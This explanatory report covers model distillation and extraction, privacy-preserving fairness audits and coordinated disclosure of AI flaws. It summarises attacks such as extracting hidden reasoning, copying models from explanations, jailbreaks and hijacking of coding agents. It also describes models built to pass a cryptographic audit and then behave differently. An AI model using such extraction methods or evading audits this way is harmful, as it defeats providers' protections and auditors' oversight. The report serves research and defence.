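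This argument is strongest for dangerous skills. OpenAI's experiment supports it there, since full traces from defensive work improved the student's scores on tests of exploiting software. The argument is much weaker for many of the skills in the government's advisory, such as creative writing, customer service dialogue and coaching. Copying these may harm OpenAI's or Anthropic's business but hardly threatens public safety. A model that a company developed on its own could also lack safeguards, so distillation makes the problem worse mainly by giving such developers stronger models sooner.

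Critics think commercial interest lies behind the appeal to safety. O'Shei, who wants to use the traces to supervise agents, objects to treating them as no less proprietary than a model's weights. On this view, hiding the reasoning can make the model less safe for the people using it. Just Security acknowledges another objection, that American developers trained their own models on material scraped from the internet. Many authors now suing those developers did not agree to this, much as Anthropic did not agree to MiniMax's use of Claude.

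Anthropic's conduct is some evidence against the most cynical reading. Distillers pay for access, and the company says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing them. But a company might also refuse these customers to avoid helping a cheaper rival, so the lost revenue does not show which motive was stronger. The companies' policy requests do not show this either. Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which could slow the spread of dangerous models but would also hold back its competitors.

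The safety argument would be more convincing if providers matched their restrictions to the danger. They could, for example, protect traces about cybersecurity and biology strictly while giving approved researchers more access to traces about arithmetic or office work. OpenAI's current usage policy, dated November 20, makes no such distinction. According to 日本時事新聞, it prohibits attempts to extract protected reasoning even by people who are not training a model. As described, the policy would also cover studies like the one by Panfilov and colleagues, which alerted OpenAI to a risk to its users.

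### The unsettled legal status of distillation

Distillation without permission usually breaks a provider's terms of service, but it is less clear whether it breaks any law besides contract law. OpenAI's new policy forbids customers from using its models to create training data, grade answers or select data for a competing model. A provider can close the account of someone who does this and could sue for breach of contract. However, a judgment would be hard to collect from a company in China that had signed up under false names.

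Just Security considers two theories for criminal prosecution. The first treats the collected answers as stolen trade secrets, but whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets is a novel question, since the provider sells them to anyone who asks. The second uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and may fit better because the distillers used fraudulent credentials to get past access restrictions. Under this theory the offence would be using false accounts, so it might not cover a company that distilled a model through an honest account. In either case, American prosecutors would struggle to bring defendants from China to trial.

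The article therefore recommends imposing sanctions in stages. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to them. If they continued, the government could cut off their access to American cloud computing and eventually freeze their assets. The first step requires reasonable cause based on specific facts, which is a fairly low legal standard.

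That first step has already been partly tested. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. According to the September advisory, the company had nevertheless distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Zhipu was not listed for distillation, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that restricting exports to a company will not by itself stop it from buying answers through proxies.

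OpenAI supports new legislation that would let the government identify and sanction foreign organisations that extract capabilities. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies made a broader proposal in 2025, urging Congress to create tools to criminalise intentional distillation that violates a provider's terms. Such a law would give companies considerable power to decide what counts as a crime, because they write the terms. It could cover a researcher who trained a small student model to find out what rule a credit-scoring service follows, unless Congress limited the offence to fraud or commercial copying.

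## Fairness audits and explanations that reveal the model

A company that uses a model to choose borrowers or job applicants may have to disclose more about the model than it would like. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated decision systems. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act concerns the right to an explanation, for instance when a model refuses someone a bank loan. Complying with either law can release information that helps an outsider copy the model, but a fairness audit needs to release much less than an explanation does.

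### What an explanation adds to a decision

A yes or no from a lender contains at most one bit of information, but an explanation can contain much more. A counterfactual explanation might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been $3,000 higher. This is useful to her, but it also reveals a point on the boundary between the model's approvals and refusals.

Another kind of explanation is the gradient, which lists how quickly the model's score changes with each input. If the lender scores applicants with a linear model, w·x + β, the gradient is w, so one explanation reveals every weight.

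Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, compared 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Thirteen concern model extraction, nine membership inference, and four the reconstruction of private inputs, with one study counted twice.

| Explanation | What an attacker learned |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Enough to copy a small image classifier to 95% accuracy with 10 queries, compared with 1,000 using bare labels |
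| Counterfactual | Enough to build a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time, after 1,000 queries |
| Score for each input's contribution | Another person's private inputs, exactly in the case of some linear models |
| Influence of each training record | Who was in the training data, but only with privileged access to the model and its training |
| Simplified version of the whole model | Who was in the training data, sometimes more clearly than from the original model |

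Oksuz and colleagues decline to rank the types, because the studies attacked different models and assumed different background knowledge. Results vary widely even within one type. In one setup, a membership test based on counterfactuals identified 5.13% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, but in several others it did little better than guessing. Some attacks also improved for reasons unrelated to the explanations, such as a better way of choosing queries.

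The attack in the third row of the table is the most worrying for applicants. The attacker uses the explanations he receives to learn how scores relate to inputs, then applies this to a report that another customer has shared or lost. Differential privacy in training does not help that customer, because her record may never have been in the training data. In another study, explanations revealed people's race or sex even when the model had never received that information, because other inputs acted as proxies for it. This also matters to a fairness auditor, since it suggests that the model could discriminate indirectly.

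Withholding explanations is only a partial defence, because an attacker can sometimes construct their own from the model's ordinary answers. Adding noise has mixed results. One set of measures cut membership leakage by between 46.5% and 95% with little loss of usefulness, while another barely affected extraction. Oksuz and colleagues found little mature evidence about language models.

### Estimating a gap without learning the model

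A fairness audit does not have to explain individual decisions. Suppose an auditor wants to know the gap between two groups' approval rates, p₁ and p₂. If she tests n randomly chosen applicants from each group, her 95% margin of error is about

m = 1.96 · √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

If the true rates are 60% and 50%, the auditor needs 753 applicants from each group to estimate the gap to within five percentage points, and 2,092 to get within three. The formula doesn't depend on the model, so these sample sizes are the same for a simple scorecard and a huge neural network.

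Learning the whole model means being able to predict its decision on any applicant, and more complex models take more queries to learn. To copy a small neural network from its decisions alone, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of about 72 times the 1,506 queries that this auditor needs for the five-point margin.

However, even a small number of queries can reveal a model. An auditor can work out every parameter of a logistic regression with 50 inputs from 51 answers if they include exact confidence values. Even without confidence values, 1,506 yes-or-no decisions might be enough to make a reasonably accurate copy of such a simple model. But the auditor's estimate depends only on how many people in each group the model approved. Those two totals fit into about 20 bits, whereas the separate decisions could contain up to 1,506 bits. The owner could report only the totals, but the auditor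 would then have to trust that they were correct.

### Asking about pairs of people

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, by Ajarra and Basu, proposes a compromise. The auditor picks one person from each group, and the owner returns only the difference between the two decisions:

f(x₁, x₂) = h(x₁) − h(x₂)

Here h is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. An answer of +1 means the model approved only the first person, and −1 means it approved only the second. Zero means it approved both or refused both, without revealing which. The average of the answers over random pairs gives the gap in approval rates.

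The auditor learns the function f, called a bias probe, instead of h. The auditing program, ALeBi, starts with a set of candidate functions, queries only pairs on which the remaining candidates disagree, and discards the candidates that turn out to be wrong. The probe also shows where the gap is widest. On COMPAS, a dataset used to study predictions of reoffending, it showed larger disparities for non-white people with several previous arrests. Ajarra and Basu warn against treating such patterns as causes.

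An answer of +1 or −1 reveals both decisions in the pair. With approval rates of 60% and 50%, half of random pairs would produce one of those answers, so the auditor would still learn roughly half of the individual decisions.

Ajarra and Basu also prove that recovering the model from such answers is NP-hard, but only in a narrow sense. Given a finite list of candidate models and a finite list of permitted pairs, it is hard in the worst case to find a limited set of pairs that distinguishes all the candidates. An attacker who can ask about every permitted pair does not need to find such a set and can simply eliminate candidates one by one. The same argument would also apply to ordinary yes-or-no answers, and people have copied models using those, so the theorem is weak evidence that pairs are safer.

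A second result compares how hard it is to learn the model with how hard it is to learn the probe. It uses the star number, which measures how hard it is to narrow down a set of candidates by choosing good questions. The star number is infinite for linear classifiers with two inputs, but only 3 for the probes in a constructed example. That example assumes a fixed rotation that turns the data of each person in one group into the data of a person in the other, which does not hold for real applicants. Ajarra and Basu show that this gap can disappear if the auditor may pair anyone with anyone, because some pairs then reveal as much as individual decisions.

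The experiments used linear models, random forests and small neural networks, trained on COMPAS, German credit records and student data. After 1,000 queries, ALeBi usually estimated the gap more accurately than direct sampling or an audit that reconstructs the model, although reconstruction was sometimes exact. On COMPAS it was also more accurate than an earlier specialised method, with an error of about 0.002 percentage points compared with 0.005, but this difference is too small to matter in practice. A better reason to use ALeBi is that it revealed substantially less about the model than reconstruction did.

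ALeBi also has a version for owners who lie. It asks about many similar pairs and accepts the most common answer. In a COMPAS test where the owner could falsify answers with 40% probability, the error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The guarantee holds only if the owner lies less than half the time, and at 40% it needs more than 50 times as many queries.

Sampling is also easy to use with language models. An auditor can submit job applications under names that suggest different groups, ask for a yes or no, and compare the rates. The case for confidentiality is harder to extend to them. Ajarra and Basu tested no language models, and their theory assumes a known set of candidate models that give simple decisions. A language model answers in text, which reveals far more than +1, 0 or −1, so somebody would have to reduce each pair of answers to a comparison before the auditor saw it. This step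 would protect little if the model had a public API, because the auditor could buy the full answers like any other customer. It makes more sense for a model that an employer keeps inside its own hiring system.

### Making the owner prove the result

An auditor can also let the model's owner do most of the evaluation and check a small part of it. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how to do this for any rate, such as the share of harmful answers from a chatbot. To certify a rate to within g, the owner evaluates about 1/g² cases and the auditor about 1/g. If g is five percentage points, that is roughly 400 cases for the owner and 20 for the auditor, ignoring constant factors. Comparing two groups' approval rates takes four such certificates.

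The method tolerates some disagreement between human judges. If the owner's and the auditor's judges differ on 1% of cases, the usable margin shrinks from five points to three. If the cases come from real people, the auditor still has to collect about 1/g² of them herself. Generated cases reduce that work but may represent small groups poorly. Couteau and colleagues designed the method to save auditors effort and do not promise that it keeps the model secret.

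Zero-knowledge proofs are designed to let a model's owner prove how the model behaved without revealing it. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties them to one model, and then proves mathematically that this model produced a certain result. This is already practical for the small models that lenders often use. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports proofs of single decisions that take less than a second to produce and 135 to 327 milliseconds to check.

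Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, calculate a limit on the gap between groups from the model's weights and summary statistics about the population, such as census figures. They then prove that the calculation is correct, instead of proving decisions one at a time. The proof took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters, and they estimate that an earlier approach would need about four days for one with only 62,000. The auditor gets a fairness score based on upper limits, which tracks the actual gap but does not measure it.

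Proofs take longer for language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that takes 803 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU) to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. If each of the 1,506 applications in the earlier example needed one such pass, the proofs would take about 14 days, which is slow but practical for an annual audit. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a model's score on chosen test texts. For a model of the same size, it takes 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers in a 512-token test.

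In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* said such proofs required too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters. That already looks outdated, because Xia and colleagues list a commercial system that proves the output of Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens a second on one GPU.

### Running the audit inside sealed hardware

Trusted execution environments, which Cai and colleagues favoured for checking a model's identity, can also run an entire audit. In Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues' *Attestable Audits* (2025), the owner loads an encrypted model into the sealed hardware and the auditor loads encrypted tests. The hardware publishes only the score, with a signed record of which model and tests produced it. Neither side sees the other's material, and users can later check that they are using the audited model.

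The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same processors cost $2.61 without the protection, and an unprotected GPU cost $0.12. Newer hardware has removed most of this penalty. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% on well-configured GPUs and 30% to 40% on badly configured ones.

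For large models, sealed hardware therefore requires much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but more trust. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured only speed and assumed that the protection works. *PAL*M* (2026), a similar system for checking properties of generative models, assumes that the processor and GPU work as their makers promise, and excludes physical attacks. That exclusion matters when the company under audit owns the building that houses the machine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, which makes the result more trustworthy, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the model or the tests.

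### Who decides what the audit can see

All these methods limit what an auditor learns, and an owner with something to hide would want the same limits. In Ajarra and Basu's general framework, the owner can prepare the pool of cases from which the auditor chooses, to avoid leaking sensitive information. A dishonest owner could leave out the people whom the model treats worst.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows that a provider who knows the test data in advance can build a model that passes even a valid cryptographic audit and then behaves quite differently. The proofs were sound, but they covered only the data in the audit. One model had a certified accuracy of over 99% but scored below 30% on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable.

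Luck and colleagues recommend fresh test data that is independent of the model and its training data. The owner should therefore commit to the model before the auditor draws the cases. Where generated data is adequate, Couteau and colleagues suggest using a public random number, such as a lottery result, so that neither side can choose the cases. Users also need evidence that later decisions come from the committed model, because otherwise the owner could pass the audit with one model and deploy another.

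The choice of which property to test matters as much as the choice of cases. Suppose a lender approves half of each group, but selects applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other. A proof that the approval rates match would be valid, yet qualified people in the second group would lose loans to unqualified ones. An auditor who could see individual decisions and explanations might notice. Letting her choose the property, and change it after a suspicious result, would make such faults harder to hide. She will still miss some faults that she didn't think to test for, and finding those takes broader access, such as evaluators have when they work inside a laboratory.

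## Deciding what to publish and when

An auditor who finds a fault in someone else's model has to decide whom to tell, how much detail to give, and how long to wait. Software security researchers have argued about these choices for about thirty years. Most of the teams that found leaks in AI services followed the usual practice in software security of warning the provider privately and publishing after a delay, which suits some leaks much better than others.

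### What the deadline is for

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can publish it at once, but then attackers learn about it before anyone has a fix. If she instead tells only the company that makes the program, the company may take years to repair the flaw because it faces no publicity. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately, the company prepares a patch, and the finder publishes when the patch is ready or a set time runs out. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) credit much of the groundwork for this practice to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which wrote a widely adopted guide.

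The center usually gives a company 45 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, which became the standard period. The delay keeps the flaw from attackers while the company works on a fix, and the deadline gives the company a reason to hurry. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which disclosure greatly sped up the release of patches.

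Customers also learn from publication that they need to install the patch. A flaw in ordinary software often gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and many organisations run scanners that check their installed programs against the catalogue.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

Some leaks in AI services are easier to fix than ordinary software flaws because the provider can change its own servers, which protects every customer at once without anyone installing an update. OpenAI did this when it restricted combining log probabilities with logit bias. For a leak like that, 90 days is a generous deadline, and publishing afterwards gives attackers little they can still use.

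Other leaks come from the way developers train models. Memorised text, for example, stays in a model's weights even if the provider filters the answers. The book extraction method still worked on some systems when the 90-day disclosure period ended, and another 90 days might not have changed that. If the developer has released the weights, it cannot add a filter to the copies other people already have.

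AI providers themselves say that some model security problems are hard to fix. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They quote OpenAI's explanation that model security problems are poorly suited to bug bounties because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google said it does not reward jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training) because fully preventing them may be infeasible.

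It can also be hard to tell whether a fix has worked. Longpre and colleagues point out that there is no clear line between an exploited model and an unexploited one, that customers often can't see which version they are using, and that outsiders may be unable to reproduce a problem after the provider changes something. Many fixes are also partial. Random padding, for instance, made the Whisper Leak classifier less accurate but did not stop it from working.

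A waiting period lets the provider add filters or warn its customers even if no complete fix exists. But when the period ends, the researcher has to decide whether to publish an attack that still works.

### Openness and its critics

Nicholas Carlini, who worked on many of the studies described above, thinks researchers should usually publish. In *Career Update* (2025), he writes that the science of security and flaws in machine learning "should be open by default", because the field has more to learn in a limited time than any one organisation can work out alone. Others add that publicity makes companies act, and that users can't judge a risk they have never heard of. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), MIT researcher Shayne Longpre says that software companies once did not want to hear about security bugs either.

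Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against assuming that what is true of software is true of AI. They were responding to a debate about GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics of the delay borrowed their arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed it to prepare.

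Shevlane and Dafoe argue that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on the case. It helps attackers most when they are capable enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". It helps defenders when they did not already know about the problem and a good fix exists that is easy to distribute.

Mechanical locks are an example of a technology in which a published flaw can be expensive to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in every affected building. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

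Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication reduces security in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. This is mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are on average harder to change than software. That reason hardly applies to attacks on AI services, where the target is a computer system that its owner can change. They also ask whether a weakness is built into the system, which is more relevant here. This consideration favours publishing the log probability attack, which two companies could restrict centrally, and counts against publishing a working method for extracting personal data from models already in use.

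Their framework also leaves out benefits other than security, as they acknowledge. Extraction gives writers evidence for a lawsuit and lets people find out that a model has stored their addresses. A researcher could reasonably publish for those reasons even if doing so slightly harmed security overall.

They also reject the common excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned this way, nobody would ever hold anything back, so they suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Carlini's team made a better argument. Two groups had found the log probability leak at almost the same time, so attackers might find it too. Both groups were experts, however, so this is better evidence that a rival AI company could find the leak than that an ordinary criminal could. Rivals matter more for this attack because they have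 the most use for another company's architecture.

### What happened after researchers spoke up

Providers acted when researchers reported leaks, and the first fixes came before publication in the log probability, Whisper Leak and encrypted reasoning cases. This is good evidence for reporting with a deadline but weaker evidence that publication itself is necessary, though a deadline would have little effect if researchers never published.

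Publication without a demonstration of harm achieved less. Matthew Green's post on encrypted reasoning led to no known fix, and the companies acted only after another team recovered real passwords. Vendors took much longer to address model extraction. According to Piao and colleagues, Google and Microsoft were the first to state that their disclosure policies covered it, in 2023, seven years after the study that copied Amazon's classifiers. Some vendors may have accepted such reports earlier under general terms, so the delay could be shorter.

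There is better evidence that publication helps other researchers. The first cache audit examined providers, and later teams used the same idea to find that gateways were still pooling their customers' prompts. The team that decoded hidden reasoning had read Green's post.

That last example also supports restraint, since a capable team of distillers could have turned the same post into a working attack just as quickly.

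No known attack has been linked to the publication of any study discussed so far. This is only modestly reassuring, because an eavesdropper leaves no trace and a provider that finds an attacker using a published method may not say so. There is also little evidence so far that publication lets users judge their own risk, since the Whisper Leak paper did not name the providers that declined to fix the problem and the *KBF* audit kept its resellers anonymous.

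Overall, the record supports publishing after a deadline when a provider can fix the leak on its own servers. It provides much less guidance on leaks that will persist as long as the model is in use.

### Publishing some of it

Researchers can publish only part of their work, and what they leave out determines whom they slow down. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that a new idea mainly helps skilled people who could not quite have come up with it themselves, while finished code mainly helps people with less skill. Trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

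Withholding code should stop amateurs, but it would hardly hinder the companies accused of large-scale distillation, because they employ plenty of engineers. Carlini's team withheld measurements instead, keeping the hidden sizes of two OpenAI models private. This protected OpenAI's information but didn't make the method any harder to repeat.

Delaying a release helps only until somebody reproduces the work. In 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that OpenAI's staged release was futile. For several months, the team behind Grover, a model designed to generate fake news for others to study, gave the largest version only to researchers who asked by email. The team then released it to everyone.

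A researcher can also publish a result without the method. *Leak It* did something close to this with its masked totals for personal information. Without the method, however, outsiders can't check the claim or test whether a later fix works.

Anthropic uses a more formal version for flaws it finds in other people's software. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can compute their hash and confirm that it matches the published one. Anthropic promises in *About this dashboard* never to remove a hash. A hash proves only that Anthropic had the details by the time the hash appeared on the page, not by the date listed beside it, which comes from the company's own records and can be earlier.

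Academic researchers could use hashes too. They often worry that another team will publish first while they wait for a provider to act, and a hash would let them prove later that they had already made the discovery.

### What conferences ask of authors

Security conferences have turned some of these habits into rules. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy tells authors who find a vulnerability in a deployed system to explain what they have done about it. It considers 45 to 90 days' notice before publication consistent with authors' ethical obligations. Since 2025, USENIX Security has required a discussion of ethics and a statement about sharing code and data. It expects authors to share both by default and to justify any exception, such as withholding attack code.

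Machine-learning conferences ask broader questions. NeurIPS uses a checklist that covers harmful uses and safeguards for risky releases, and ICML asks for an impact statement. Longpre and colleagues used their ICML statement to warn that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. Piao and colleagues listed the people and companies their research could affect, but judged the risks fairly low because they studied policies rather than people.

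These rules make authors think about consequences and give reviewers something to question, but they come late. A team usually writes its ethics section after it has run the attack, and a reviewer can ask for fewer details in the paper but cannot undo the collection of somebody's data. A 45- to 90-day window also assumes that the provider can do something useful in that time.

### When the researcher works for an AI company

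Much of the research on model leaks comes from employees of AI companies, who need their employer's permission to publish. On April 1, 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. According to Investing.com's summary of the report, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the purpose was to keep a competitive advantage. "Strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members to let them publish, according to the report as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers entirely, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models.

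A six-month embargo is about twice as long as a normal disclosure window and has a different purpose. A disclosure window ends once the provider has fixed the flaw or had a chance to, while an embargo for commercial reasons can continue long after users are safe or delay a warning they need.

Carlini had left DeepMind a month before the report. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had published his recent work only by pushing it through regardless of the rules. This is one side of a dispute, and Carlini chose not to describe his specific complaints in public. But Google DeepMind employed most of the people who wrote the log probability paper, so a company that makes such research hard to publish could considerably reduce how much of it appears.

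He moved to Anthropic, which he believed treated safety research as something to share rather than as a competitive advantage. He formed this view before starting work there, and acknowledged that he had received assurances other employees might not get.

Companies can also influence what a paper says. In an earlier Reuters article, Dave and Dastin reported that Google reviewers had asked for changes to a paper on understanding foreign languages, and that its reference to mistakes made by Google Translate was then softened. Such changes are harder for readers to detect than a company's silence on a subject, because readers have no way to tell that a sentence used to be more critical.

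### OpenAI's rules for other people's flaws

AI companies also find flaws in other organizations' software, and OpenAI is willing to wait longer before publishing these flaws than outside researchers usually are with flaws in OpenAI's own products. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) keeps reports private by default and sets no fixed deadline. The company normally publishes only with the software maintainer's consent. It can publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw, the maintainer does not respond or does too little, or the law requires disclosure.

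OpenAI expects its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which may take longer to fix properly (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). This is a good reason to be patient with a volunteer who maintains a free program and suddenly receives dozens of reports, but a weaker reason to give a large company unlimited time. OpenAI alone decides when a maintainer has been too slow, and its disclosure policy allows it to depart from its own procedures.

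The policy does not cover flaws in OpenAI's own products. For those, OpenAI asks people not to publicise the details while it works on a fix, aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, and promises to keep those reports confidential.

### Bounties that buy silence

Piao and colleagues found that 40% of the AI vendors they studied ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, while 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Nine of the ten policies that took a position on model extraction accepted reports of it, compared with three of 11 for jailbreaks. Google's bug bounty covers model theft and the extraction of training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025).

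Vendors seem keen to hear about leaks of their own secrets, and Piao and colleagues attribute this to the value of the vendors' intellectual property. But all nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data also accepted reports of it, so bounties do not protect only the provider.

Bug bounty programs can require researchers to keep their findings secret. In May 2025, a security researcher who believed that OpenAI was showing users answers meant for other people reported this by encrypted email instead of through the company's bounty platform, Bugcrowd. The researcher objected to terms that, in their reading, prohibited any discussion of a finding even after OpenAI had fixed it. *FLARE-AI*, however, lists OpenAI's Bugcrowd form among the nine of the 12 reporting systems it surveyed that allow public disclosure. The terms may have changed, or they may allow disclosure only with OpenAI's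 agreement.

The researcher received an automatic acknowledgement, sent a reminder in June, and heard nothing more. After 47 days they published a warning without technical details. OpenAI replied the next day that no one's conversations had leaked. When an audio file was too long, a bug had cut the input down to nothing, and the model had invented text in response to the empty request. A fix was already in place. A detailed financial report on a real company in Kazakhstan had convinced the researcher that the leak was real. They then noticed that the report's figures were suspiciously round and did not match public filings, and they apologised.

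OpenAI could have prevented the false alarm by having a person answer the email. The researcher probably contributed too by cautiously leaving the reproduction steps out of the warning, which kept other specialists from checking it and pointing out the mistake. Researchers who withhold their method need to be more certain of a result before they publish it.

Companies can also pay for a report of a flaw without telling their customers about it. The security researcher Aonan Guan found that outsiders could take over coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub and steal passwords and access keys. According to The Next Web's 2026 article *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic rated the flaw critical, paid $100, and added to the security section of its documentation. GitHub first said it could not reproduce the problem, then paid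 $500. Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the three published a security advisory or requested a CVE number.

Silence did more harm here than it would have with a leak on a provider's own servers, because some customers were using older versions of the tools and had to update them to be safe. Nobody told them to, and their scanners had no CVE number to look for. The Next Web blames the lack of an established procedure for flaws in AI agents, which come partly from the model's behaviour and may have only partial remedies. This is a weak excuse, since another Anthropic tool for developers had already received three CVE numbers, and a notice can describe a partial remedy.

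OpenAI's policy is generally not to join other companies' bounty programmes when it reports flaws to them. OpenAI gives no reason in the policy, but staying out also means it isn't bound by any confidentiality terms attached to the payments.

### One report for every provider

A leak in one AI service often affects others, because providers build and run their models in similar ways. The teams behind Whisper Leak and the log probability attack each had to contact many companies themselves. In March 2025, more than 30 researchers proposed a better system for reporting flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper led by Longpre. He described the existing arrangements as "a little bit of the Wild West", according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

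Stanford HAI describes three recommendations. Researchers would use a standard form to report flaws and follow rules such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy. Companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who followed these rules. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every company it might concern and keep a public record of how those companies responded. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, endorsed the proposal.

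*FLARE-AI* surveyed 12 flaw-reporting systems, whose forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Almost none of the forms asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although the people who receive reports consider this essential for deciding what to fix first. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same problem.

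The same group then built a reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. A reporter answers as few as six required questions. The system produces a machine-readable report, suggests which developers, security agencies and databases should receive it, and lets the reporter choose among them. It doesn't store reports by default, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers.

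Sharing reports is more awkward when the flaw allows model extraction. A rival provider may have the same weakness and need the warning, but it could also use the method to copy another company's model. A coordinator could first tell each company only which feature to restrict, then send the full method once all of them had acted. FLARE-AI leaves the choice of recipients to the reporter, who may not know which companies to trust with which details.

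Few parts of the 2025 proposal are in regular use. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released the reporting system on July 1, 2026 as a demonstration (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). It delivered reports to only a few organisations, although anyone could download a finished report and send it themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but that does not mean they agreed to act on the reports they receive. According to a news column on traeai, members of the group also consulted on a bill, announced in Congress in June, that would give the US government a central role in tracking such flaws.

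A month after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. A better reporting form can save a researcher the day or more that Zhu and colleagues estimate it takes to notify a dozen organisations separately, but a company can still ignore the report, leave the flaw unfixed, or fail to warn its customers.

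## Access and legal protection for outside researchers

A researcher who studies a hosted model needs an account with the provider, and the provider can close it. The provider can also sue her, because every customer accepts terms of service that forbid much of what an audit involves. Researchers have been asking providers to promise protection from both since 2024. Providers have put more effort into inviting a few evaluators they choose, who see far more than any customer does.

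### How the terms reach honest audits

By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google barred customers from reverse engineering their services and from using them to develop competing models. Google's developer terms also prohibited attempts to extract or replicate any component of the service, including the model's weights. OpenAI's terms prohibited attempts to discover the underlying components of its models, and its November 2026 policy prohibits extracting protected reasoning for any purpose.

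Providers need such clauses to act against companies that copy their models through thousands of false accounts, but the clauses apply whatever the customer's motive. Someone who measures a model's hidden size is discovering an underlying component, even if she only wants to know when the provider changes the model. An investigator who copies a credit-scoring model to see how it treats postcodes has trained a model on its outputs. She could argue that her copy doesn't compete with anything, and might well be right, but she may already have lost her account by then.

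*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate problem caused by usage policies. These policies generally prohibit requests that elicit harmful answers, and violating them also violates the terms of service. But to test whether a model will give instructions for self-harm, a researcher has to ask it for them. Longpre and colleagues concluded that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws.

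Criminal law is less of a threat to outside researchers in the United States than it used to be. In 2020, in a case brought by academics who wanted to test websites for discrimination, a federal court held that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue researchers for breach of contract or close their accounts. The department's definition also covers only the testing, investigation or correction of security flaws, and it isn't clear that a model's favouring male applicants or reproducing the text of a novel counts as a security flaw.

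### Suspensions and warnings

In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film artist, found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. According to an article he wrote with the scientist Gary Marcus, Midjourney banned him after he reported his first results, and again after he opened a new account. Longpre and colleagues, including Southen, cite that article as evidence that companies had suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

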